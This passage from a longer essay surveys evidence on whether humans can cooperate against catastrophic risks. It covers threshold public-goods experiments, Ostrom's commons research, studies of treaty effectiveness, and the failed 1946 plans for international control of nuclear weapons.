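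Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. When the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. In another condition, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerized wheel picked it after everyone had paid. None of these groups avoided the loss. They bought 77 chips on average, and only one of the ten bought more than 100, the minimum needed to have any chance. Groups that knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss did about as badly.

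Students who didn't know the threshold proposed more chips than those who did, an average of 166 instead of 152, and pledged slightly more. But 82 percent of them then bought fewer than they had pledged, compared with 2 percent of those who knew the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg liken this to climate negotiations, in which governments agree on a goal and then pledge too little to reach it.

The same researchers then asked how much uncertainty it takes to ruin cooperation. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of R chips. Each extra chip bought within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05. A selfish student will therefore buy a €1 chip if

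0.05 + 15/R ≥ 1, which means R ≤ 15.8.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared five conditions, each with 100 students.

| Threshold in chips | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
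| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second condition each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss, whereas every group facing a threshold of 140 to 160 suffered it. Cooperation therefore failed where the theory predicted. The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so the two papers probably share those groups and shouldn't count as fully independent evidence. The theory isn't completely right, because it predicts that selfish students would buy nothing in the last three conditions, but most students bought at least some cheap chips.

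Other researchers have found similar results. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and that groups did especially badly when they didn't even know how likely each possible threshold was. Governments facing an existential risk are closer to the second situation, since nobody can give them reliable probabilities.

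Better science might help if it narrowed the range of possible thresholds. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) tested this by giving groups a warning partway through the game. A warning that located the threshold to within 10 percent increased cooperation, though not reliably, but one that narrowed it only to within 30 percent didn't help. The paper also cites evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

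### Leaving something for the next group

In these games, the people who pay for prevention also benefit from it. But most people who would benefit from preventing extinction haven't been born and can't reward anyone for it. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced the intergenerational goods game to study this problem.

Each "generation" consists of five people who share a pool of 100 units, and each person can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next generation. If they take more, it stays empty forever. After each generation there is an 80 percent chance that another will follow. A selfish player takes 20 units whatever the others do, because an empty pool hurts only later generations.

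The researchers started 20 pools and let each person choose how much to take. About 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10 units, yet only 4 of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation were still full, and none were by the fourth. A minority had emptied the pool in most groups.

Hauser and colleagues started another 20 pools in which each of the five players proposed an amount and then received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. Selfish players would still have voted to take everything, so the rule worked only because most people were willing to give up some money for strangers.

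A rough calculation shows why the rule matters so much. If each person has a 68 percent chance of showing restraint, all five will do so 15 percent of the time, but at least three will do so 81 percent of the time. Voting also raised the share of people who proposed 10 units or fewer to 88 percent, perhaps because they no longer had to fear that others would make their sacrifice pointless. At that share, a majority would show restraint about 99 percent of the time.

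Voting lost most of its benefit when it didn't bind everyone. In a third version, three people in each group had to follow the median of their own proposals while the other two took what they liked. In that version, 32 percent of groups both inherited a full pool and left one behind, compared with 6 percent without voting and 100 percent with full voting. The researchers also simulated longer games by drawing at random from the players' decisions. After 15 generations, 84 percent of pools survived under full voting and 1.5 percent under partial voting. If pools under full voting kept failing at the same rate, fewer than a third would last a hundred generations.

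In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) repeated the game with 415 people and a stricter limit of 40 units. They told some groups the limit and others only that it was between 30 and 50. Without voting, 17 percent of groups that knew the limit left a full pool, as did 23 percent of those that didn't. With voting, the figures were 88 and 85 percent.

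Uncertainty therefore did little harm here, although it had ruined cooperation in the chip-buying game. This is probably because everyone in a group receives the same amount, so voters can't leave the sacrifice to others. But the true limit was always 40, so groups that took between 31 and 40 units counted as successes even if they didn't know the limit. Those groups might have emptied the pool if the limit had been lower, so the 85 percent figure probably overstates how safely groups behaved.

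### Talk and punishment

States rarely let a majority vote bind them on matters of survival. They mostly rely on talking and on the punishments they can impose on their own. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner studied both in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's claim that promises are only words unless someone can enforce them.

In one study, groups of eight students repeatedly divided tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared one that paid less as the group put more into it, much as boats catch less when too many work the same fishery. In the harder version of the game, where each student had 25 tokens a round, groups that couldn't communicate earned 21 percent of the maximum possible profit from the shared investment. One discussion raised this to 55 percent, and repeated discussions raised it to 73 percent,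 although nobody could enforce the groups' agreements.

Fines worked badly when students couldn't talk to each other. Students who could pay to fine each other earned 37 percent of the maximum before subtracting the fines and fees, and only 9 percent afterward. Some used fines to take revenge on whoever they thought had fined them. Groups that discussed the problem once and then chose to adopt their own system of fines did best, earning 90 percent of the maximum even after paying for it. These groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, since they chose to have fines, but they at least show that students can design a system that works.

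Marco Janssen and colleagues (2010) found a similar pattern in a more realistic game, in which players harvested a regrowing resource on a computer screen. Costly punishment didn't increase the harvest unless players could also talk. FORRT's *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* lists 21 experiments that a large team later reran, including those by Janssen and Hauser. The main result of each of these two held up.

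Even very limited communication can help. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), volunteers played the collective-risk game in groups of 3, 7 and 11, and some could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen. Groups that could communicate kept paying even when they had fallen far behind. But larger groups succeeded less often. Free riders didn't pay more as failure approached, so more cooperative players had to make up the shortfall.

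A threat to fine defectors is also more credible than a threat to end all cooperation. Irwin, in *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2008), recommended letting cooperators punish defectors without withdrawing their own cooperation. Fines make this possible, but someone still has to collect them when the defectors are states.

### Unequal players and elected representatives

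Countries differ greatly in wealth, which gives them more to argue about. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) gave players in the collective-risk game between €20 and €60 each, and poorer players contributed a larger share of their money than richer ones. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) reported the same pattern and asked players what each person ought to pay. If everyone had paid what they considered fair, the groups would have missed their targets. Goodwill may therefore not be enough if rich and poor countries disagree about what each owes.

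Governments also negotiate on behalf of citizens who can vote them out. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016) studied this with 630 students. Some of them formed "countries" of three, each of which elected a representative to play the collective-risk game with five others at 90 percent risk. Between games, voters could re-elect or replace their representative. They tended to elect selfish players, who paid less than their share and left the fairer representatives to make up the difference. The fairer ones nearly did, so electing a selfish representative usually benefited the voters. This can continue only while enough other countries are willing to pay extra.

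### How far the results apply to states

In these experiments, small groups of ordinary people often succeed when they know what the danger is and the same rules bind everyone, and they often fail otherwise. This counts against the strongest form of structural pessimism. Hauser and colleagues randomly assigned people to different rules for managing the same resource, so a difference as large as 6 percent versus 100 percent must come mainly from the rules.

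But the stakes were tiny. Hauser's players could earn a bonus of at most $1, so taking a fair share instead of the maximum cost them 50 cents. Both teams that used this game cite evidence that people behave similarly when the stakes are about ten times higher, but that is still a few dollars. A government that gives up a weapon may risk its independence. It also has far more to lose from a catastrophe than these players did, so it's hard to tell whether larger stakes would make cooperation more or less likely.

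The players were also mostly students or people who do small tasks online. They were usually anonymous strangers with no history of conflict, and they finished the game within an hour or so. Diplomats have more experience of negotiating, but they also have rivals and allies, and they answer to governments. Recent experiments haven't come much closer to international politics. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) studied online groups of about five people facing a fictional flood. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used language models as the players, so its results are evidence about those models but not about how people would behave.

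Group size could matter even more. In the 2012 experiment, 2 of the 200 students who knew the threshold bought far fewer chips than they had pledged, and each caused their group to fail. If one player in a hundred behaves like this, a group of ten has a 90 percent chance of containing none, but a group of 190 has only a 15 percent chance. Groups can protect themselves by contributing enough extra to make up for a defector. This doesn't work if a single defector can cause the disaster directly, for example by releasing an engineered virus.

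The biggest difference from the real world is that the researchers acted as a government. They counted every contribution correctly, carried out the votes and stopped players from hiding what they had done. In Ostrom's experiment, students could decide whether to have fines, but the researchers still collected them. The experiments therefore show that people can cooperate once they have good institutions, but give much weaker evidence that people can build and enforce them by themselves.

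Outside the laboratory, Hauser and colleagues found that among 128 countries, the more democratic ones scored higher on an index of sustainable energy policy, even after adjusting for income, corruption and several other factors. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. It also concerns decisions within countries, where a government can make the losing side obey. A state that expected to lose an international vote on its weapons could refuse to take part, leaving the remaining states in much the same position as the three bound players in partial voting.

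## Field studies of commons and statistical studies of treaties

In most of those experiments, the researchers wrote the rules and enforced them. Villagers who share a pasture or a canal usually have to write and enforce their own, and some have done so for centuries. Elinor Ostrom compared many such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990), and in 2009 she shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for her work on the subject.

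By the late 1980s, Ostrom's colleagues at Indiana University had listed nearly 5,000 case studies of shared resources, written by anthropologists, historians, foresters and others who rarely read each other's work. Ostrom used only studies that were based on long fieldwork and described the resource, its users, their rules and the results. She then picked a few institutions because they had lasted, the youngest for over 100 years and the oldest for over 1,000. Because she chose these cases for their success, they can't show how often people succeed. Ostrom wrote that they demonstrated the feasibility of self-government "but obviously not the likelihood". She also studied some failures to see whether they lacked something the successes had.

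One success is Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people. In 1483 its residents formed an association to regulate their shared mountain pasture and forests. A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed over the winter, so a villager can't keep adding animals as Hardin's herders do. Cheating is hard to hide, because officials count the cows to work out how much cheese each family will get. The official who enforces the rule keeps half of the fines. Outsiders who buy land in the village don't get grazing rights with it. The anthropologist Robert Netting found in the 1970s that the villagers still enforced the rule and that the land was as productive as ever.

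Fishers at Bodrum, on the Turkish coast, did much worse. In the 1970s the government encouraged some of them to build trawlers, but then rarely enforced its rule that trawlers stay three miles offshore. The first trawlers made good money, which attracted more boats until the fleet as a whole spent more than it earned. By 1983 about 400 fishers belonged to six groups with different interests, including trawler crews, spear fishers and charter boats that fed tourists. Almost any limit on fishing would have favored one group over another. A cooperative tried to settle their disputes but had disappeared by 1983. The fishers of Alanya, who successfully shared out their fishing grounds, were a much smaller group.

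### The design principles and how well they hold up

The rules differed from place to place, but Ostrom thought the lasting institutions shared eight features, which she called design principles. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested these principles against 91 later studies. They split three principles in two and looked for each of the resulting eleven in 77 cases. The percentages below come from their counts.

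| Design principle | Present in successful cases | Present in failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 94% | 27% |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 85% | 56% |
| 2a. Rules on use suit local conditions | 100% | 50% |
| 2b. Users benefit in proportion to what they put in | 92% | 10% |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 77% | 30% |
| 4a. Somebody monitors the resource and its users | 91% | 36% |
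| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 93% | 11% |
| 5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offenses | 76% | 37% |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 93% | 57% |
| 7. Outside governments let users make their own rules | 90% | 65% |
| 8. Large systems have several levels of organization | 87% | 65% |

The two principles about monitoring address why people bother to catch cheats. Theorists had expected that nobody would, since whoever catches a cheat does the work while everyone shares the benefit. Ostrom found that good rules make monitoring easy or reward it. Where farmers take turns to irrigate, the next in line waits by the canal and makes sure that the previous one stops on time. Patrols in some Japanese forests could demand sake from the people they caught. Monitors also learn whether others are keeping the rules, and so whether they can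 safely do the same. First fines were usually small, since a generally reliable neighbor might break a rule in an emergency.

Every principle was more common in successes than in failures, though the difference for the last one narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the samples are small (22 to 63 cases per principle) because many authors didn't mention every principle. Cox and his co-authors also worked at Ostrom's university, though they took precautions against bias, such as following the original author's judgment whenever it differed from theirs. Studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles supported them at least as well as studies designed to test them, so wishful thinking by the original authors probably doesn't explain the result.

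Cause and effect are harder to establish. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests in which those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once their forests were in trouble. Others object that the principles are too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, for instance, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go.

Later research has partly addressed both problems. In 2016 Jacopo Baggio and colleagues examined combinations of principles in 69 cases. They found that clear limits on membership matter more for mobile resources such as fish, and monitoring matters more for forests and irrigation water, while fitting the rules to local conditions matters for all of them. In 2021 Tara Slough, Daniel Rubenson and colleagues reported randomized trials in six countries, in which outsiders helped 400 communities start monitoring a shared resource and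 left 347 others alone. Monitoring modestly reduced overall use of the resource. These trials are better evidence of cause and effect than case studies, and they show that a useful institution doesn't always have to develop locally. They also suggest that adding a single principle doesn't achieve much.

### From villages to the planet

There are fewer states in the world than people in Törbel, so numbers alone don't make global cooperation harder. A more important difference is that villagers can keep outsiders off their pasture, so they know they will benefit from their own restraint. Nobody can exclude a country from a stable climate or from the absence of nuclear war. States can sometimes draw a boundary around the dangerous activity instead. This is much easier for making weapons-grade uranium, which takes large plants that few countries have, than for a technique that any good biology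 laboratory can use.

Monitoring and dispute settlement have global counterparts in inspectors, satellites and international courts, although a state can usually refuse to appear before a court. Gradual penalties also exist, mainly in trade. But a small first fine makes sense only if everyone can survive the first offense. Ostrom describes a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, when a single farmer could do great harm by breaking the dikes to steal water. The guards were as tempted as anyone, so all the men patrolled the dikes together every night, watching each other, until the drought ended. People can evidently keep up nearly total surveillance for a while, but the danger from engineered viruses may never end.

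States seem to meet the seventh principle easily, because no world government exists to stop them from making their own agreements. But the governments above Ostrom's local groups often also supplied courts and laws that made local agreements enforceable, and states have nothing equivalent above them.

Ostrom's villagers were also fairly similar in wealth and culture, and they expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, advantages that aren't on her list. Swiss villages that could change their rules only by unanimous vote adapted more slowly to rising wages than villages with looser requirements. Treaties generally bind only the states that accept them, so the world is in roughly the same position as the villages that required unanimity.

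The villagers could also make mistakes and try again. Ostrom thought it almost impossible to get such rules right the first time. Suppose any new set of rules has a 30 percent chance of working. A village that can survive its failures has an 83 percent chance of finding a good set within five attempts, but a world that can't survive the first failure has only a 30 percent chance. In *Science* in 1999, Ostrom and four colleagues listed having only one globe to experiment with among the obstacles to global cooperation. Paul Stern was more hopeful. In 2011 he concluded that most of the principles carry over to global resources and risky new technologies, but that the list needs changes.

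### Polycentric governance

Ostrom's answer to the problem of scale was polycentric governance, in which many decision-making bodies at different levels act with some independence. She had seen it work among Californian water agencies, and in a 2009 paper for the World Bank she applied it to climate change. She argued that cities, companies and countries shouldn't wait for a global treaty, because many of them can benefit from acting now. Cleaner transport, for example, reduces local air pollution and fuel bills as well as emissions. Independent efforts also let people compare policies and copy the ones that work, which allows some of the trial and error that a single global treaty would lack.

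She acknowledged that polluting industries might move to places with weaker rules, and that some governments would still free ride. Tiffany Morrison and colleagues argued in 2019 that writers on polycentric governance had paid too little attention to power. If an oil company or a large state is one of the centers, it can shape the rules for the others.

How much separate efforts reduce an existential risk depends on how they combine. Every ton of carbon that a city doesn't emit helps, whatever other cities do. But if six of the ten laboratories in the unilateralist's curse example adopted a perfect safeguard, the chance that someone publishes the virus instructions would fall from 40 to 19 percent. That reduction is worth having, but the remaining risk is large, and the risk might not fall at all if the most reckless researchers moved to the other four laboratories. Polycentric governance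 therefore seems better suited to climate change than to dangers that a single actor can cause.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

States have signed over 250,000 treaties, so researchers can also measure directly how well treaties work. The most ambitious attempt is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). Steven Hoffman writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that, over ten years, his team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects numerically. They considered only treaties among more than two countries, and combined the results of the 82 better studies statistically.

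Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. The team found no measurable effect, on average, for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some treaties may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labor.

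Outside trade and finance, the only feature negotiators can choose that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. The team had announced beforehand, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that it would compare policy areas and enforcement mechanisms, so it didn't just pick out these patterns after seeing the data. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort, except in trade and finance.

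That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Governments choose which treaties to join, so members differ from non-members before the treaty takes effect. If the states that join an environmental treaty already planned to cut pollution, the treaty will look more effective than it is. Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic favor, knowing that little will happen if they break them. Countries with bad records would then be overrepresented among the members. Good studies try to correct for this, but researchers can't observe a government's private intentions.

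The finding on enforcement has the same weakness, since governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to comply with. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway.

Trade is also an unusually easy subject for a treaty because members can enforce the agreement by withdrawing their own concessions. If one country raises its tariffs, another can raise its own in return. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this with human rights, where no government gains much from another's compliance. In disarmament, every state has an interest in whether any other state cheats, which is why inspections matter so much there. Oversight may therefore be valuable for a treaty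 whose members fear each other, even if it does little for one whose members hardly care about violations.

Statistical studies can provide very little evidence about whether the treaties most relevant to human survival work. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade and finance "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied". Security treaties are especially hard to study because the events they are meant to prevent are so rare. Suppose a treaty halved the annual chance of nuclear war from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of fifty years without a nuclear war would be 78 percent with the treaty and 61 percent without it. Fifty years without a nuclear war would therefore be only slight evidence that the treaty worked, even though it might have saved billions of lives.

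### Who builds the institutions

If treaties need enforcement and villages need monitors, someone has to provide both. The political scientist Robert Bates, whom Ostrom quotes, observed that a new institution is "subject to the very incentive problems it is supposed to resolve." Everyone would like somebody else to create it, and its founders have the same limited foresight and trust as the people it is supposed to help. This second-order problem is probably the pessimist's best answer to anyone who proposes better institutions.

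The usual reply is that a few actors with strong interests can start the work. In the social dilemma with ten states, each is 2 better off if all contribute than if none do. Suppose an inspectorate that could make all ten contribute would cost 3 to set up. No state would pay for it alone, but two could split the cost and each come out 0.5 ahead, while the other eight paid nothing. The two founders wouldn't need everyone's help from the beginning, though each state would still prefer that two others paid, and the other eight would have to let the inspectors in.

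Ostrom's study of water users around Los Angeles shows how this can work. Cities, companies and farms were pumping so much groundwater that the sea had begun to seep into some of the basins. Each had reason to keep pumping, and according to the second-order argument none of them should have spent anything on changing the rules. They did so anyway, in small steps that were each useful on their own and made the next one less risky. They formed associations with modest dues, roughly in proportion to how much each member pumped. The dues paid for surveys, from which the users learned for the first time how large the basins were and how fast the water was disappearing. With this information they went to court and negotiated binding limits. Pasadena, the largest user in one basin, started the lawsuit there. Later the users of two other basins created a public district that could tax pumping.

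The same approach doesn't always work on a larger scale. San Bernardino County, next to Los Angeles, is bigger than nine US states and has fifteen groundwater basins. In the 1960s its Mojave Water Agency tried to settle water rights for a vast area in one lawsuit, with help from an attorney who had worked on the Los Angeles cases. But the users had formed no associations, and they couldn't agree on whether they shared a single basin or whether all of it was running short. After recall elections and years of quarreling, the agency suspended the suit in 1974. A court didn't approve a settlement among most of the users until 1996, after the city of Barstow had sued. The users had thirty years to recover from a bad start because water tables fall slowly.

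The people in both places had ordinary minds and selfish interests, so the comparison is evidence against the idea that human nature alone determines whether people cooperate. But the Los Angeles users also had courts that could enforce their agreements, and California paid a third of the litigation costs. Countries have neither advantage, but they have still built some institutions step by step. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began with 23 countries in 1947 and grew into the World Trade Organization in 1995, helped by the fact that members could expect to make money at each stage.

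An institution needs people to keep pushing for it after it is founded. Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen argued in 2015 that treaties on social problems need incentives for the parties, ways to secure compliance, and coalitions with the resources to press for implementation. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* applies these conditions to a voluntary code on hiring health workers from abroad. Four years after the code's adoption, most informants in four rich countries said it had led to no significant change in policy.

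Small steps are also harder to find when the danger is a weapon. A government can exchange data or set up a hotline at little risk, and it benefits even if no further agreement follows. Giving up weapons before inspections are reliable could leave it exposed to a rival that cheats, and letting in inspectors first might reveal where its weapons are. The early steps may be easy but do little to make the later ones safer.

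## Attempts at international control of nuclear weapons since 1945

Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union had to decide who should disarm or admit inspectors first, and they never agreed. Whether they could have agreed is a question of counterfactual history, or reasoning about what would have happened if a past event had gone differently.

### Standards for counterfactual history

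Many historians treat counterfactual reasoning as a parlor game, since nobody can rerun the past. Philip Tetlock, who later ran the forecasting tournaments, and the political scientist Aaron Belkin tried to make it stricter in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). The University of Turku's *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020) discusses their six criteria. A counterfactual claim should specify which event changes and what would result. The principles connecting the two should be consistent with each other and with the change. The change should contradict as few known facts as possible, which rules out giving Napoleon missiles. The principles should also fit accepted theories, fit the statistics, and have other consequences that researchers can check.

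The economist Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without railroads, partly because somebody would have invented the car engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars would also have built railroads, so Fogel's explanation undermines his assumption that there were none.

In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, Lebow (2000) replies that political scientists have hardly any accepted theories to check such claims against. He also asks researchers to consider what else a hypothetical change would have affected. If Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba instead of blockading the island. But he would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion eighteen months earlier, which might have toppled the communist government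 that later accepted the missiles.

Long chains of events are also improbable. If a story needs five events and each has an even chance, the whole story has a 3 percent chance. Lebow warns that this doesn't make the actual outcome inevitable, because many other stories were possible too. Someone who claims that a particular plan would have worked has to defend every step of it, but showing that humanity could have controlled nuclear weapons only requires that at least one of many possible plans could have worked.

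The wording of a question can affect how inevitable an outcome seems. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when all more violent endings became impossible. These questions are logically equivalent, but the experts saw more room for chance when they answered the second. Asking why control of nuclear weapons failed may therefore make the failure too easy to explain, while asking how it might have succeeded may make success seem more achievable than it was.

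### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 the US State Department asked a small panel for a plan. The administrator David Lilienthal chaired the panel, and its leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Two months later, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed something more radical than inspections. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work.

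The panel thought inspectors could never keep up with rival national programs, since much of the work on nuclear power is also work toward a bomb. It wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and to run all the dangerous plants. Countries could still have power stations, but only with fuel that was hard to turn into weapons. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

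President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, so he rewrote it. He presented his version on June 14, 1946, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan of his own.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
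|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The international authority owns or leases them | Private industry runs them under license or inspection | No international ownership |
| American bombs | The US gives them up in stages, with no dates | The US gives them up once nobody else can build any | The US destroys them within three months |
| Violations | Left open | Swift punishment that no state can veto | Each country punishes its own violators, and the veto stays |

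Baruch also wanted to start with a survey of Soviet uranium. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its secret reserves and its secret research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Gromyko's plan was flawed because it, too, asked the other side to take the first irreversible step. The Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building any.

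Baruch fought hardest over the Security Council veto, though it hardly mattered. If a great power had broken the treaty, the only serious response would have been war, and other states could have gone to war whatever the Council decided. Baruch made this misjudgment worse by telling the American public how important the veto was, which left him little room to compromise.

At the end of December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) places this vote in the Security Council, but the council had only eleven members at the time. The plan needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union had a veto there, so the Soviet abstention was enough to stop the plan.

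### The original plan without Baruch

Truman soon regretted choosing Baruch, and with a small change in events he could plausibly have sent a diplomat who presented the Acheson-Lilienthal report unchanged. But the plan would still have failed unless the US Senate agreed to give up the bomb, Stalin let a foreign body own mines and plants on Soviet soil, the technical safeguards worked, and the arrangement survived the crises of the next few years. If each of these four steps had an even chance, the plan would have had about a 6 percent chance of success. If Stalin's consent had only a 5 percent chance and the other steps remained even, the total would fall to about 0.6 percent. These probabilities are only illustrations, but much higher ones are difficult to defend.

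Stalin's consent is the least likely step. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians think he was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and was set against foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, which introduces a collection of documents from Stalin's papers, describes Stalin and his foreign minister as following the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement was possible or even desirable.

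The original plan also had some of the same faults as Baruch's. The Americans would still have handed over their bombs last, and the panel set no date for them to stop making more. The plan also relied on "denaturing", or mixing another form of uranium or plutonium into fuel to make it useless for explosives. The panel admitted that a determined country might undo this, and other scientists attacked the idea almost at once. Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) records that within two weeks of publication, General Leslie Groves, the military head of the bomb project, had gathered a group of the project's scientists to reconsider how much safety denaturing offered. Denaturing never worked as the panel had hoped, and without it the authority would have had to control ordinary power stations too.

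A better safeguard would not have removed what Zaidi and Dafoe call a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union, while any loose enough to be safe for the Soviets would have reassured nobody. Flawless reasoners would have faced the same trade-off.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. In a 1974 article, *The Quest for Security*, the historian Barton Bernstein blamed both governments equally, arguing that neither would take the risks that the other required. Both judgments count against the idea that Baruch's vanity caused the failure. He made the American offer worse, but a better offer would probably have failed too.

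### An earlier approach to Stalin

In 1944, before the bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on controlling it. That September, two of Roosevelt's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, recommended sharing scientific information and warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Roosevelt and Churchill decided to keep the project secret and arranged for someone to make sure Bohr wasn't leaking information.

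This alternative needs an even smaller change than the first, because Roosevelt already had Bohr's proposal and only had to accept it. In *A World Destroyed* (1975), the historian Martin Sherwin presented the decision as a real choice, in which Roosevelt knew of Bohr's idea and preferred an Anglo-American monopoly. The timing was also better than in 1946, because Stalin didn't give his own project the highest priority until after Hiroshima and so had less to give up in 1944.

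It is harder to explain how telling Stalin would have prevented an arms race. His spies had already told him about the project, so the news would have been valuable mainly as a sign of trust, and he seldom took such signs at face value. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. Telling him might also have had a side effect of the kind Lebow warns about, since Stalin might have started his crash program a year earlier if Roosevelt had treated the bomb as important enough for a summit.

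Nobody can be very confident about how Stalin would have responded to an earlier approach. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that most of the documents from his papers concern talks in the last three months of 1946. They are better evidence about the vote than about what he might have done two years earlier. An earlier approach would have had few downsides and might have made the first years of the Cold War less hostile, but the case that it would have prevented the arms race is weak.

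A different Soviet leader might have mattered more than a different offer. Zaidi and Dafoe mention the historian Vladislav Zubok's suggestion that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. Lebow considers illness one of the most believable ways for history to have gone differently, because it has nothing to do with politics. Stalin's death in 1953 provides a partial test of Zubok's claim. His successors helped end the Korean War within five months and later withdrew from Austria, but they also tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1953 and went on building weapons. They were easier to deal with but didn't want to disarm. Leaders who had never owned the bomb, however, might have found it easier to do without one.

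Cognitive limits caused harm mainly in Washington, where most officials expected a long American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car, and he believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Secrecy made such errors hard to correct. In early 1946, one group of military planners assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The test surprised almost everyone, although Bush and Conant had estimated the interval roughly correctly in 1944.

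Better forecasts would have given the Americans more reason to compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that this would have been enough, and they list much more farsighted policymakers among the large departures from actual history that might have brought success. But knowing how soon the Soviets would have a bomb could have pushed the Americans toward war. Several generals and columnists wanted to destroy the Soviet program before it produced a weapon. They failed partly because other officials thought there was no hurry, and partly because the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and didn't know where to drop them.

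### World government or mutual restraint

Many people at the time thought all these plans were too timid. Albert Einstein argued in the *Atlantic Monthly* in November 1945 that war was inevitable as long as sovereign states had great power, and that only a world government could prevent it. He wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to form it, and suggested inviting the Soviet government to write the first draft of its constitution. He worried that a world government might become a tyranny, but feared another war more.

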